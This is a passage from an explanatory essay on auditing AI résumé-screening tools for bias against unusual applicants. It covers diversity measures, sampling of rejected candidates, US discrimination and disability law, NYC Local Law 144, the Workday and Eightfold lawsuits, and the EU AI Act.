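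$$D=1-\sum_i p_i^2,$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of people with background *i*. Suppose 50% of applicants for a programming job have a computing degree, 20% another degree, 20% a short course and 10% are self-taught. Then *D* is 0.66. If the shortlist is 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, *D* falls to about 0.35.

That drop might be harmless, since computing graduates could be better at the job. The auditor should calculate *D* for a shortlist that recruiters made from the same applications. The auditor should also repeat the exercise with other categories, such as career breaks and previous industries, because a tool can preserve the mix of degrees while rejecting everyone who has changed career.

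To find out whether the rejected applicants were any good, the employer has to test some of them. It could pass a random sample of them to the next stage without telling the interviewers, then follow those it hires. In the earlier vacancy, the recruiter leaves 510 of the 600 applications unread. If 30 of those applicants get an interview and six pass, the best guess is that about 100 of the 510, or 20%, would have passed. With so few interviews, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 10% to 37%. Combining the results of ten similar vacancies would narrow the range to roughly 16% to 25%. An auditor interested in one small group, such as the self-taught, would need to sample more of them.

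This part of the audit is the most informative, but employers are least likely to agree to it because it uses interview slots on people with low scores. Firms that already assign applicants to recruiters at random can get some of the same information without these extra interviews by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones, as Li and colleagues did.

The auditor should also change only the wording of applications, score them again, and measure the share of applicants who move across the cut-off. Castleman and colleagues' pairs of equally qualified résumés don't isolate the effect of wording, because the two résumés also differed in demographic signals. Rewriting can also change the facts by accident. The researchers checked 80 of their generated pairs by hand and found minor errors in four. If a tool fails the test, the employer can remove the summary before scoring or average the scores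 of several rewrites of each application.

### What American law tests

US discrimination law compares protected groups, such as races and sexes. If a tool has an adverse impact on one of them, the employer generally has to show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business. An applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer as well.

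A tool can therefore pass an adverse-impact test and still fail an audit for sameness. For example, a tool might shortlist 40% of programmers with degrees and none who are self-taught. If self-taught programmers make up the same share of applicants in each sex and racial group, the tool selects every sex and racial group at the same rate.

Adverse-impact law sometimes indirectly protects people without credentials. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma, because the requirement excluded far more Black applicants than white ones and the company hadn't shown that it was related to the work. The government now enforces this principle less. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing it contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.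 But the memo doesn't repeal the law, and applicants can still sue.

Disability law comes closer to protecting unusual individuals. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not use a test or criterion that screens out or tends to screen out a person with a disability, unless it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant doesn't need group statistics. If a video tool marks down the autistic engineer's level voice and the job involves no public speaking, the engineer has a plausible complaint even if other autistic applicants did well. The employer must also make reasonable accommodations, such as offering a written interview. But applicants rarely know what a tool measured or why it gave them a low score.

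New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated tools. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool in advance. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{the group's selection rate}}{\text{the highest group's selection rate}}.$$

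For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio between these shares, and the audit doesn't have to cover age, disability or career history. It also doesn't have to check whether the scores predict anything, so a tool that ranked people at random would probably do very well. Auditors can also miss problems by pooling jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in individual positions that disappeared when they combined the positions.

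### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* may settle how far a software vendor is responsible when its customers reject applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include alleged violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

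Workday, which is based in California, disputed that the state's civil rights laws applied. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this position "odd" and said it would leave the company subject to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world".

In August, The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) described the suit's possible consequences as far-reaching, though the claims were still allegations. A victory for Mobley would give vendors a strong reason to test for differences by race, age and disability, but much less reason to care about career changers.

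### Which unusual applicants have protection

American law treats the applicants from the earlier examples quite differently. The table adds an older programmer and someone who writes their own plain cover letter.

| Applicant | Is the unusual trait protected? | Best legal argument |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic engineer | Yes, as a disability | The tool screens out a disabled person for something the job doesn't need |
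| Programmer aged 58 with a long, old-fashioned résumé | Age is, the style isn't | Age discrimination, though US courts disagree on whether applicants can rely on adverse impact alone |
| Database administrator returning from six years as a carer | Generally no | A filter for career gaps excludes far more women than men |
| Self-taught programmer | No | A degree requirement excludes far more people of one race or sex |
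| Writer of a plain cover letter | No | Probably none |

The carer and the self-taught programmer can win a legal claim only if the requirement that excludes them also screens out one protected group more than another. Even then, the employer can defend the requirement by showing that the job needs it. No general rule obliges American employers to give unconventional people a chance, and a firm may lawfully hire forty computing graduates with identical careers if it doesn't discriminate in doing so.

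The European Union's AI Act covers every applicant and classes software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Providers of this software must check their data for bias, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. Employers must tell candidates when they use a high-risk system, and rejected candidates can in many cases ask for an explanation of its role. A tool whose scores change sharply when an applicant rewords a résumé might not meet the robustness requirement, but the Act does not require a varied shortlist.

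The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Employers should check which date is in force before relying on the later one. A separate ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

In the United States, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* could give all applicants a right to see what a tool recorded about them. According to Mills, the case tests whether AI scoring tools fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers consumer reports such as credit files and background checks. An employer that plans to reject someone because of such a report must first give them a copy, and they can dispute errors in it. If the same applied to hiring scores, the returning database administrator could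 discover that a parser had omitted half her work history and have the record corrected. This would not help her if the record was accurate and the employer rejected everyone with a six-year gap.
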